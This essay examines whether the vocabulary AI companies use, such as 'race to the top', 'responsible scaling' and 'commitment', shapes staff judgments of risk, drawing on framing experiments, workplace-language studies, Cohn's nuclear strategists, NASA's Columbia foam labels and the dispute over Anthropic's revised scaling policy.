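The forecasts are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The forecasts also measure only delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining to improve its security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could have benefits beyond the 2 or 3 days of delay.

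The July signers had stressed the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Four months later Anthropic slowed down alone, which is consistent with the signers' point because a delay this short may reduce its lead only a little. Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction and values the 14-day wait partly as practice. Although his group would rather pause first, it describes its own recent research as work on "pacing".

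## Experiments on whether wording changes judgments of risk

The July signers all read the same letter, so their comments can't show whether the word "pace" affected their judgment. Psychologists have tested the effects of wording on other topics by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of a text, then checking whether the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

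The best-known of these experiments concerned crime in Addison, an invented city. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph consisting mostly of crime statistics. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police and jails. Among those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them most, while most pointed to the statistics, which were the same in both versions.

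Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online. Changing one word in the opening sentence, from "beast" to "virus", shifted people's proposals. Thinking of a synonym for one of those words before reading a text without the metaphor had no effect. In another version, people chose which topic to investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor came first, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or prisons, against 22% of those who read "virus". The metaphor had no effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret the facts that follow. If so, a safety term such as "race to the top" should most influence recruits who hear it before they learn much about how AI companies compete.

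Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found the effect again when people picked from a list of policies, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) saw several weaknesses in the design, in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The experiments had no version of the text without a metaphor for comparison, and the researchers had not asked readers for their views beforehand. The text also contained other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might have reinforced either metaphor.

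Steen and colleagues ran four experiments of their own, adding a version that called crime "a problem" and another without the extra figurative phrases. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four. In two of the experiments, they measured people's views before and after reading, and in both, reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people saw. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The fourth had 1,026, which they calculated was enough.

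Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. Their argument depended on how one policy in the list, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, was classified. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform. They combined part of the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new experiment of their own, and found that 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus".

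This support is weaker than it sounds. Under the old classification, the same data showed an effect in the wrong direction. Even under the new one, chance alone would produce a gap this large among 876 people about one time in six. The result is statistically significant only in a model that also accounts for factors such as sex, age and politics. The metaphor clearly affected how many people chose neighborhood watches (32% after "virus" and 20% after "beast"), but whether this fits the theory depends on what people think a neighborhood watch is for.

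A second new experiment was a cleaner test because it dropped the disputed option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. The effect was in the predicted direction but less than half as large as in 2011.

| Experiment | People compared | Favored enforcement after "beast" | Favored enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphors | 485 | 74% | 56% |
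| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The 2014 row shows people's first choices under the old classification and leaves out those who read that crime was "a problem".

Researchers on both sides of the dispute have since reached similar conclusions about metaphors in general. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review that Thibodeau co-wrote, describes metaphors as only slightly more persuasive than literal language. Burgers, who worked on the failed replication, later helped combine the results of many experiments and also found a small effect. It is less certain that "beast" and "virus" in particular sway people. The review still accepts the original finding that they do, but adds that only Democrats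 and Independents showed the effect, because Republicans favored enforcement whichever word they read.

People who write about AI sometimes cite the original result without mentioning the dispute. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, presents the result as established. It also says that people who thought of crime as a virus empathized more with criminals, but the 2011 experiments did not measure empathy.

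### The average effect

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It covered only experiments that compared a metaphor with a plain version, which excluded the 2011 study but included all four experiments by Steen and colleagues.

The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the average answers of people who read a metaphor and people who read a plain version, divided by how widely individual answers typically vary. The average *d* was 0.11. If answers follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who read a metaphor lean further in its direction than the average person who read the plain version, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Experiments published in journals found somewhat larger effects than those in dissertations and conference papers, so the true average may be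 a little lower.

Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.04, compared with 0.22 for metaphorical ideas, which can shape a text without any figurative words. For example, a journalist can treat an election as a race just by reporting who is ahead. For AI companies, this suggests that the phrase "race to the top" has little effect by itself, and that a habit of judging every decision by whether the company might fall behind has a larger one. Zarkesh described such a habit at Anthropic.

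The effect was larger on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, than on attitudes, such as which policy to support (0.29 against 0.10). Ten of the experiments measured what people intended to do, and their combined results showed no statistically significant effect. None measured what people did. So a metaphor may change how an employee understands a situation without changing whether she would vote to delay a model.

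### Wars, races and holding back

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, tested the word "race" by asking people to read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The article described these efforts as a war against climate change, as a race against it, or without a metaphor. The participants were 3,000 Americans on an online platform, according to The Conversation. The "war" version made people see more urgency and risk than the "race" version did, and made them more willing to conserve. Responses to the version without a metaphor tended to fall between the two.

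"Race" may therefore make a danger seem less pressing than a plain description would. It is unclear whether this applies to AI companies, because they are racing each other, whereas everyone is on the same side in a race against climate change.

Feeling more alarmed doesn't always change people's minds, either. In a later experiment by Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), war metaphors for climate change raised anxiety most among Republicans. But Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* reports that Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become more willing to act.

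Research on cancer is more relevant to the choice between racing and pausing, because people can lower their risk of cancer partly by holding back, for example by drinking less alcohol and eating less red meat. In *The war on prevention*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) suspected that people don't associate holding back with fighting an enemy. They ran three studies that used small changes in wording to present cancer either as an enemy or in some other way. People who read the enemy wording thought less readily of holding back and were less willing to do it. The wording did not make them more willing to have check-ups or treatment.

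Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph were enough to produce the effect, but cautioned that "these are small studies". He and Schwarz found the same pattern in follow-up research. In USC Dornsife's *Casting cancer as a 'war' or 'battle' may harm health, study finds*, Schwarz explains that people facing bad odds "don't eat salad" because they want big weapons.

A pause is the AI industry's version of holding back, and a runner who stops usually loses. By analogy, the word "race" might make people less likely to think of a pause, or less attracted to one when they do, without making them keener on other safety work. The cancer studies don't test this prediction.

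The third cancer study also suggests a remedy. People found limiting themselves more appealing when Hauser and Schwarz described it as a way of fighting the enemy. In another paper, they cite evidence that describing the sun as hostile makes people more willing to wear sunblock, which is easy to think of as a defense. So the effect of a metaphor seems to depend on whether the action fits it. Pausing fitted Anthropic's 2023 version of the race to the top, but not the version left after the company dropped its promise to pause.

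### Flattering labels and messages about AI

Experiments on labels are a closer match for "responsible" and "safety" than experiments on metaphors, because neither word is a metaphor. The 2024 review describes one in which people spent more of an unexpected payment when it was called a "bonus" than when it was called a "rebate". A bonus sounds like extra money, while a rebate sounds like money that people already had.

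It also describes an experiment relevant to whether noticing a loaded word protects readers from its influence. Participants read a report of an alleged sexual assault that called either the accuser or the accused man a victim. They tended to side with whichever person was called the victim, but the effect was significant only among those who said the language had influenced them. These participants had apparently treated the label as a hint about who deserved support. Someone who notices "responsible" in a policy's title might similarly take it as evidence that the company is careful. In the 2015 analysis of the crime metaphors, by contrast, people who had forgotten the word were influenced as much as those who remembered it.

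Two recent experiments on AI come close to testing this, although neither compared the companies' terms. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Because the messages gave people different information about AI, this is evidence that information matters. A company's choice of label could have a much smaller effect.

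*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design that would be better suited to testing the companies' vocabulary. To find out whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, the researchers surveyed people's views of AI, gave them randomly chosen packets of material about its risks, and surveyed them again. Replacing "pause" with "pace" throughout such a packet would directly test the employees' choice of word.

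### From readers to AI company staff

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public who read a text once. AI company staff know far more about their subject, have heard the main objections, and encounter the same terms for years. Some of these differences should weaken the effect of wording, and others could strengthen it.

Settled opinions should weaken the effect of wording. The review reports that framing effects can shrink, vanish or backfire among people with strong views, such as Republicans on crime. An engineer who has argued for years about whether AI companies should pause is unlikely to change her mind because of a company's choice of words. Knowing the counterarguments should also make her less susceptible, because she can supply the description that the company's term leaves out.

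Staff may also start out less worried than the public. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed American voters and AI experts about 18 risks. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development. If staff resemble the experts, they have less worry for a reassuring term to reduce, though the July comments show that some staff are very worried.

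The evidence on whether expertise protects people from the effects of wording is mixed. In one experiment in the review, people who knew little about basketball valued a player more if he "made 60%" of his free throws than if he "missed 40%". Fans weren't swayed, because they knew that 60% is poor. But physicians choosing between treatments have responded to whether the figures described survival or death, and public policy professionals have shown similar effects. The review suggests that experts fall back on the wording when a problem gives them little chance to use what they know. An AI researcher reading a test score can probably use what she knows, as the basketball fans did. She may be more easily swayed, as the physicians were, when she judges whether her company's presence makes a catastrophe less likely, because she has no record of past cases to check against.

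Knowledge can strengthen some framing effects. When a news report emphasizes one side of an issue, well-informed people without strong opinions can be more affected, because they can more easily connect the emphasis to what they already know. A new researcher who understands the models well but hasn't thought much about company strategy fits that description.

Trust should also strengthen the effect, because people resist a message more when they doubt the speaker and accept it more readily from someone like themselves. The experiments used anonymous texts about places like Addison, whereas staff hear these terms from colleagues they respect.

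Wording could also have a different effect on staff who work in a second language. In an experiment with Indian participants, metaphors had the usual effect on those who used English with friends and family, but not on those who used it mainly at school or work.

Years of repetition could strengthen or weaken a metaphor's effect. The 2011 experiment on what people chose to investigate suggests how the effect might grow. If a metaphor leads someone to look for information that fits it, what she finds may strengthen her belief and lead her to look for more. But repetition can also make a phrase stale, and "race to the top" is no longer new to anyone who has worked at Anthropic for a year. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found that metaphors had very little effect on attitudes on average, with a correlation of 0.07, but that the correlation rose to 0.42 for a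 single new metaphor early in a message about a familiar subject.

Of the framing effects whose duration researchers have measured, a few faded quickly and others lasted several weeks, but Flusberg and colleagues found no systematic work on how long such effects last. Most employees stay at a company much longer than several weeks, and during their time there they go from reading its terms to using them.

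## How people take on the language of their workplace

If everyone at an AI company says "race to the top", the company may have taught them the phrase, hired people who already used it, or lost people who disliked it. Suppose half of a company's 100 employees use the phrase. The share rises to about 60% if ten of the others learn it, if the company hires 25 more people who use it, or if 17 of those who don't use it leave. Someone who compared only the percentages at the start and end of the year couldn't tell which had happened.

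The phrase can change employees' minds only through learning. To tell the three routes apart, researchers have to follow the same people from their first day at work to their last.

### Ten million emails

Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, did this at a mid-sized American technology company. They analyzed 10.24 million emails that 601 full-time employees exchanged between 2009 and 2014, and used personnel records to see who left and whether they had chosen to. For each employee, they calculated a monthly score for "cultural fit":

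1. Software sorts the words in her emails into 64 categories, such as swear words, negations and various kinds of pronoun.
2. For each category, it calculates the share of the words she sent (*O*), the share of the words she received (*I*) and the average of the two (*M*).
3. It measures the gap between the two sets of shares as *JS* = ½ Σ *O* log₂(*O*/*M*) + ½ Σ *I* log₂(*I*/*M*), adding up over all the categories. The gap is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.
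4. Her fit is −log *JS*, so a smaller gap gives a higher score.

Suppose, to simplify, there are only two categories of words, "we" words and everything else, and "we" words make up 10% of what her colleagues send her. If she never uses them, the gap is about 0.052 and her fit is 3.0. If they make up 5% of her own words, the gap shrinks to about 0.007 and her fit rises to 5.0.

Srivastava and colleagues chose these categories to capture style and leave out the vocabulary of particular tasks. Two engineers who both often write about "responsible scaling" could still be a poor match if only one of them swears. Swearing explained more of the differences in fit at this company than any other category, followed by words about religion and family. The study therefore measured something broader than jargon and is only indirect evidence about how people pick up a term such as "preparedness".

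The scores predicted people's careers quite well. Employees with high fit (at the 95th percentile) had a 48% chance of becoming managers by the end of their third year, 1.5 times the chance for those with median fit and 2.7 times that for those with low fit (at the 5th percentile). Employees with low fit had a 46% chance of having to leave within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit.

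These figures don't establish that sounding like one's colleagues leads to promotion. Ambitious or socially skilled people may be better both at matching others' style and at their jobs. Srivastava and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing each departing employee with herself over time, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. They acknowledge that the causation could also be reversed, with people writing differently because they expect to succeed or fail. Because the score compares what an employee sends with what she receives, it can also fall when her colleagues change how they write to her, as they might if they knew she was about to lose her job.

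### Learning, hiring and leaving

Of the studies discussed here, this one is the best for distinguishing the three routes, because its data cover how people wrote when they arrived, how their writing changed and who left.

Newcomers clearly learned the company's language. The average newcomer started about 0.3 standard deviations below the company's average linguistic fit, caught up by the end of the first year, and improved more slowly after that.

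Hiring seems to have done less than the company hoped. Its head of personnel said it strongly emphasized cultural fit in hiring, yet newcomers' fit varied widely. When Srivastava and colleagues matched people who later left with people who joined in the same month and stayed, the groups' initial fit was statistically indistinguishable. One standard deviation more initial fit did lower the risk of having to leave by more than 40%, but newcomers who started with low fit and adapted quickly were less likely to have to leave than those who started with high fit and didn't adapt. The study had no emails from rejected applicants, so it can't show how much hiring had already narrowed the range of fit.

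Employees whom the company forced out had low fit from the beginning, and it declined further. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as rejection by coworkers. For about the first half of their time there, employees who chose to leave adapted as well as those who stayed, but then their fit declined, which the researchers interpret as fading attachment. Both interpretations are plausible, but they rest on only 68 forced departures and 56 voluntary ones at a single company.

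Departures therefore made the remaining staff more alike, although most of the people who stayed had also changed. If AI companies work the same way, their employees share a style both because people learn it and because some who don't fit it leave. Hiring could matter more for safety vocabulary than for style, because applicants can learn the vocabulary from a company's essays and policies but can't easily find out about its style, such as how much employees swear.

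### Online communities

Internet forums give researchers a similar record of what people wrote from their first post to their last. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied two communities of beer reviewers in 2013. According to a survey, *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), they found that members first took on the community's language and later stopped adapting. The language kept changing, so long-standing members gradually fell behind. According to the blog post *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, members typically stopped adapting a third of the way through their membership, whether it lasted one year or ten.

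Newcomers also invented terms during the first phase, so existing members learned from them too. If an AI company doubles its staff in a year, the recruits might change its vocabulary as they learn it.

*All Who Wander* (2015) found that people who took part in many communities did not drift away from a community's language over time. When the comparison included common content words, they kept getting closer to it, and those who left matched the language better than those who stayed. This suggests that people who stop adapting are not always about to leave.

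This finding counts against the assumption that people who don't talk like the group will leave it. One explanation is that members of a beer-review forum can't be fired and usually leave when something else interests them more, whereas at the technology company, the employees who were forced out had the lowest fit. The studies also measured language differently, so their results needn't conflict.

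The survey describes a study of a breast cancer forum in which long-time members used the forum's own jargon and wrote very informally. But comparing long-time and new members can't by itself show whether people learned to write this way or whether those who didn't were more likely to leave.

### Fluency without belief

Emails show how people write, and Srivastava and colleagues note that they had no access to what anyone was thinking. Two of them later worked with Lu and Chatman on *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, which separates two meanings of "fitting in". One is sharing an organization's prevailing values. The other is accurately perceiving what colleagues value, whether or not you value it yourself.

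Using emails and surveys from a technology company, Lu and colleagues argue that perceiving a workplace's culture accurately and sharing its values affect different kinds of behavior. Accurate perception helps people match their colleagues' language from moment to moment. Shared values matter more when people reflect on whether to stay. Watching colleagues can help people perceive the culture more accurately, but it has less influence on their values.

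If this is right, a sceptic who reads her company well could use its safety vocabulary perfectly. She would know that colleagues will consider the question "Does this help the race to the top?" in a meeting where "Should we be building this?" would be met with impatience. A colleague who sincerely believes in the strategy but reads people badly might keep using the wrong phrases, so an outsider who judged their beliefs by their language would misjudge both.

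It also suggests how a company's staff could come to share a language and a set of beliefs without the language changing anyone's mind. Everyone learns the words because they make work easier. Those who disagree with the company's strategy are more likely to leave, so after a few years most of the people using the words also believe in the strategy.

Still, what employees say may eventually affect what they believe. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that acting out views one doesn't hold is tiring, and that people often end the strain by changing their private views or quitting. In *Alignment at Work* (2017), Doyle, Goldberg and colleagues tried to use employees' language to distinguish norms that people have internalized from norms they follow by regulating their own behavior. The ideal study of a safety term would combine employees' emails with repeated surveys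 of what each person believed about the danger it describes.

### A year among nuclear strategists

The email studies are about ordinary office life. The best-known account of learning to talk about catastrophe is Cohn's (1987) *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. She then spent a year at a university center on defense technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training.

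The nuclear strategists, most of whom Cohn liked, called dead civilians "collateral damage" and called bombs that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation "clean". She expected to find this language repellent, and at first she did, but once she learned it she found it fun. The acronyms were snappy, and using them well made her feel that she belonged and that the weapons were somehow under control. The more conversations she had in this language, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

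She also tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she soon switched to their terms. This got her into long, detailed discussions, but she could no longer express some of her concerns. She could debate which nuclear weapons were good or bad, but it was hard to ask whether there should be any. The nearest expert term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist.

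Cohn decided that blaming the words was too simple, because the trouble comes from what the theory of nuclear strategy counts. Her best example is a sentence from a 1985 magazine article about a nuclear first strike: "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." The calculation assumes that it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and one side fires them all, it destroys 500 and has none left, while the other side still has 500. The attacker is worse off only if you count missiles and ignore the damage that 1,000 nuclear bombs did to the other country. The calculation contains no euphemism, and replacing "collateral damage" with "mass murder" elsewhere in the article wouldn't change the result.

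AI companies' thresholds could have a similar weakness. An engineer could be very good at checking whether a model has reached a "critical capability level" without ever having to consider at work whether the company should build the next one.

Cohn observed how people spoke, how they reacted to her and how her own fear changed. She inferred that the language caused this change, but other things could explain it. Most people would probably become less afraid of a subject after discussing it calmly every day for a year, whatever words they used. The workshop also offered comfortable rooms, a large fee and lunches with prominent political figures, and Cohn thought these privileges added to the thrill. She had nobody to compare herself with, such as a colleague who had spent the year discussing nuclear war in plain English.

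Other recent arrivals told Cohn that after a while "the language, itself, is not the problem". She came to suspect that strategic language mostly served to justify decisions that officials had made for other reasons. If so, the language could have changed how analysts felt about nuclear weapons without much affecting which weapons the government built.

She forgot some of her objections, at least in practice, but she later remembered them and published a fierce critique, so the language did not convert her either. Her experience supports the modest claim that a professional vocabulary can make people forget certain questions while they are using it.

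Colleen Larkin's experience, described in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), shows that a warning may not be enough to prevent this. Larkin read Cohn's article as a student in 2016, before she had learned much of the language. She later became a nuclear scholar, and has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and fall silent. She now thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response. By analogy, a recruit who has read all the criticisms of "responsible scaling" might still grow impatient with people who keep raising them.

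But Larkin also reports that the closest she has seen nuclear policy professionals come to a fistfight was in an argument over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange. They knew the vocabulary thoroughly and still argued about what it leaves out.

Nobody seems to have tested Cohn's larger claim properly. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) notes that her article has drawn many citations but little further analysis. One question Larkin says still needs research is whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

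### How NASA reclassified falling foam

NASA's vocabulary is much better documented. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced how NASA had classified falling foam over the previous 22 years.

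The original design rules didn't allow the tank to shed foam at all. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 of the tiles protecting the shuttle from heat. Engineers stated that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle landed safely, and so did later ones that foam had struck. NASA and its contractors came to treat the strikes as a maintenance or "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do before the next flight. They used three categories whose definitions fitted the foam badly:

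| Category | NASA's definition | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|
| In-family | A problem that NASA has experienced before, analyzed and understood | NASA had plenty of experience of foam loss but did not understand its causes |
| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that NASA can't completely eliminate and that is unlikely to happen again | Photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images |
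| No safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood threat that doesn't endanger the crew or the vehicle | NASA had no thorough engineering analysis to support this |

"In-family" is an especially comforting phrase because it makes a recurring fault sound familiar. But the labels also had practical consequences. When NASA called an event an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In 1997, NASA judged the damage after one flight to be "out-of-family", which led to an investigation and a series of attempted repairs.

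In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a space shuttle's external tank, from the same part that later shed the piece that hit Columbia. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling the loss an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss it had noticed from that part. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return. NASA's rules didn't require open actions to be discussed at the review before Columbia's launch, and the documents from that review don't mention this one.

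This is the clearest case here of a label affecting a decision about danger. The effect didn't depend on how the word made anyone feel, because even a manager who privately worried about foam would have gone through the same review, with the same item missing from the agenda.

It is harder to establish whether the vocabulary also changed what managers believed. The Board wrote that they seemed to have become "conditioned over time" not to see foam as a threat. To show the change, it compared two flights. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, NASA had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. In 2003, after NASA discovered the strike on Columbia, managers declined to request images of the shuttle in orbit.

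The labels may have reflected this complacency more than they caused it. Repeated safe landings would have reassured managers whatever the labels were. NASA was also under great pressure to launch part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which meant ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Treating the foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly could have delayed the next flight, so managers had a reason to choose the milder label. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed safety staff who should have acted as a check on the program but stayed silent.

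The Board held the word "operational" partly responsible for the Columbia accident. As quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, its list of organizational causes includes the "mischaracterization of the shuttle as operational rather than developmental". An operational vehicle has finished its testing, so a recurring fault looks like wear and tear, whereas engineers would need to explain the same fault in a vehicle still under development. But the list also includes tight budgets, schedule pressure and shifting priorities, and the Board didn't try to estimate how much each contributed.

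The categories probably had their strongest effect on people who joined NASA later. The engineers of 1981 knew that the tank was never supposed to shed foam. Someone who arrived in 1995 would have found files describing foam loss as "in-family", and would have had to read the original specification to learn that it wasn't allowed.

Of the AI companies' terms, the capability thresholds are the most like NASA's categories. The difference between "High" and "Critical" can decide whether work continues, as with Astra. The phrase "race to the top" has no procedure attached, so it can affect a decision only through the people who use it.

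## What employees have said and done

Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, where the evidence includes an argument about what staff used to say, a resignation that colleagues answered in public, and a large survey. None of these compared employees' words with their beliefs, let alone tracked both in the same people over several years, which would be ideal.

### What staff said the policy meant

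In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Karnofsky explained the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the old policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens but can't steer toward them, even if he changes his mind.

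In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in this way. He had been pressing them about what he took to be a broken promise not to advance AI's capabilities. He recalls that in almost every conversation they said he should hold the company to the policy, which was explicit, rather than to any vague promise of that kind. Staff also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He answered that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the rule before having to comply with it. Most of them dismissed this, and many told him he lacked the experience to judge.

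Habryka is a critic recalling private conversations, and the employees may have overstated how firm the policy was because they were defending their employer against an accusation. But another critic, Ruben Bloom, has a similar memory. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as saying that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, and that the RSP later replaced this commitment as the reason not to worry.

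In a written exchange from 2023, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This commitment applied whenever Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. He called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger had helped draft the policy, as he disclosed in *RSPs are pauses done right*.

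### What Hubinger and Karnofsky say now

Hubinger says he was answering a narrow complaint that the text was unclear, and that he never claimed Anthropic couldn't change it. He also thinks people should now put less faith in RSPs, because their success depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely.

Habryka compares this defense to a website operator assuring a worried user that the site's privacy policy clearly forbids sharing private messages, then amending the policy and sharing them. The operator described the policy correctly, but the user wanted to know what would happen to his messages. The word "actually" in the 2023 complaint supports Habryka's reading that Hubinger described what Anthropic had written when the critic was asking what it would do.

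Karnofsky remembers the project differently. He worked with METR on the idea in 2023 but joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, and that he always expected a new kind of framework to change dramatically. His earlier writing on if-then commitments supports this, since he suggested there that a company could reserve the right to stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. He couldn't recall hearing the sort of promise Habryka described, and he was surprised by how few specifics people had given about who promised what.

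Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent, so their memories don't really conflict; the two men talked to different people. In a footnote to his post, Karnofsky notes that people tell different stories about what changed, as one would expect if those people had understood the policy's goals differently from the start.

Everyone could find some support in the old texts, which contained the promise to pause, the right to revise it and exceptions for rivals' conduct. If Anthropic used the exception in version 2 to lower its safeguards, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds before its rivals do. Version 3.0 might therefore have surprised even people who had read the exceptions carefully.

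### Two meanings of "commitment"

In an exchange with Habryka that Mowshowitz reprints, the philosopher Robert Long says he thinks the disagreement is partly about the word "commitment". The word can describe a current policy, as when a café is committed to opening at seven but can announce new hours next month, or a promise, as when a builder has committed to finishing a house by June and can't move the deadline on his own. Hubinger explains the RSP as the first kind of commitment, while Habryka understood it as something closer to the second. Long thinks the word's connotations favor Habryka. He argues that someone who called the RSP a commitment should have fought the revision or should now admit that Anthropic decided to break it.

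Karnofsky began pushing for the revision of Anthropic's policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, so he doesn't accept that the company could simply change the policy at any time.

Anthropic's staff still use the word "commitment". Sam Bowman, who works there, described the new version as an attempt to work out which "firm commitments have the most leverage" in a worse political environment than the company had expected. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if you are "just playing around with different commitments".

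People both inside and outside Anthropic disagreed about what "commitment" meant. Habryka, an outsider, predicted that the company would rewrite its security rule. Karnofsky, an insider by then, had never thought of the policy as unconditional. One commenter on his post wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Another, who was wary of working for Anthropic, wrote that almost nobody in that position had expected the company to pause except in a narrow case. In Habryka's account, Anthropic's own employees believed most firmly in the promise.

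If the employees meant what they said, this is fairly good evidence that a company's language can give its staff mistaken expectations. Hubinger, at least, seems to have meant it. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and he would have had little reason to make a prediction that a critic could check if he only wanted to reassure that critic. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% in April 2026.

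Habryka doubts that the senior employees were deceived, because they had drafted the policy and were almost certainly involved in changing it. He thinks they benefited from the strong reading because it gave them social license to work at Anthropic. They could have benefited in this way whether or not they believed the strong reading.

Either way, the strong reading probably didn't come from the name "responsible scaling". Hubinger even put "pauses" in the title of his defense.

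Karnofsky also describes an internal misunderstanding. Staff interpreted "ASL-3 security" in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other ambitious but out of reach. Even so, he credits the policy with getting many teams to work on stopping users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, a goal some of them would otherwise have neglected. When colleagues considered weakening a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in their next update to a published report. The policy affected conduct much as NASA's categories did, by giving people a procedure they could follow without all holding the same view of the danger.

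### A resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a social media post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026).

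Coxon criticized the AI industry using two words it often uses, "race" and "responsibly". He questioned the strategy despite working among people who accepted it. He also urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

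These replies suggest that a company's vocabulary does not necessarily make its staff forget the danger. Cohn found that nuclear war frightened her less as she became fluent in the strategists' language, but Hubinger, who helped write Anthropic's policy and defended it for years, can still describe the worst outcome in plain words.

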